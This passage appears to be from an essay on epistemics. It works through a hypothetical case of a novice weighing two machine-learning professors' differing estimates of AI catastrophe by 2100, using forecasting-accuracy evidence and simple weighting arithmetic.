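Suppose Elena and Frank are both professors of machine learning with similar credentials and no obvious conflicts of interest. Elena puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and Frank puts it at 2%. Over the past three years, Elena has published five estimates between 14% and 22%, each with a list of what changed her mind. She cites past cases that point against her view and answers her critics' main objection. Frank has said 2% every time. He cites few past cases, and he still uses an argument that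 other researchers have publicly refuted, and hasn't responded to them.

A novice shouldn't read much into Frank's repeating his number, because on its own this habit was barely correlated with accuracy in GJP. She also shouldn't compare the sizes of their revisions in percentage points, since a forecast near zero has little room to move. His failure to answer the refutation matters more. By Anderson's standard, she should stop relying on that argument unless he defends it. But he may have other reasons for his estimate, so the refutation doesn't prove that 2% is too low.

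That leaves the general difference in how they reason. Suppose the novice rates Elena one standard deviation above the average public expert and Frank one below. With the correlation of 0.12, Elena has about a 57% chance of being the more accurate forecaster. If the novice trusted them equally, the average of their estimates would be 11%. Weighting Elena's estimate by 57% and Frank's by 43% gives about 12%. If Frank had the better habits, the weights would be reversed and the result would be about 10%.

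These weights are rough and probably generous, because the 57% refers to accuracy over many questions, and luck matters more on a single question. The choice of experts matters much more than the weights. Suppose Elena and Frank belong to a group of twenty varied forecasters whose average estimate is 6%. If the novice keeps the 57 to 43 ratio by counting Elena as 1.14 people and Frank as 0.86, the group's average rises only to 6.1%.

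Suppose the novice also chooses, before she knows the results, ten dated predictions about AI that both experts made, and Frank's turn out to be more accurate. If those ten were as informative as ten GJP questions, they alone would give Frank a 67% chance of being the better forecaster, or odds of 2 to 1. The evidence from habits gives odds of about 1.3 to 1 against him. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, combining them gives him about a 60% chance. But if all ten predictions depended on the same surprise about AI progress and were worth only three separate questions, his chance would fall to about 54%, and she should trust the two experts almost equally.
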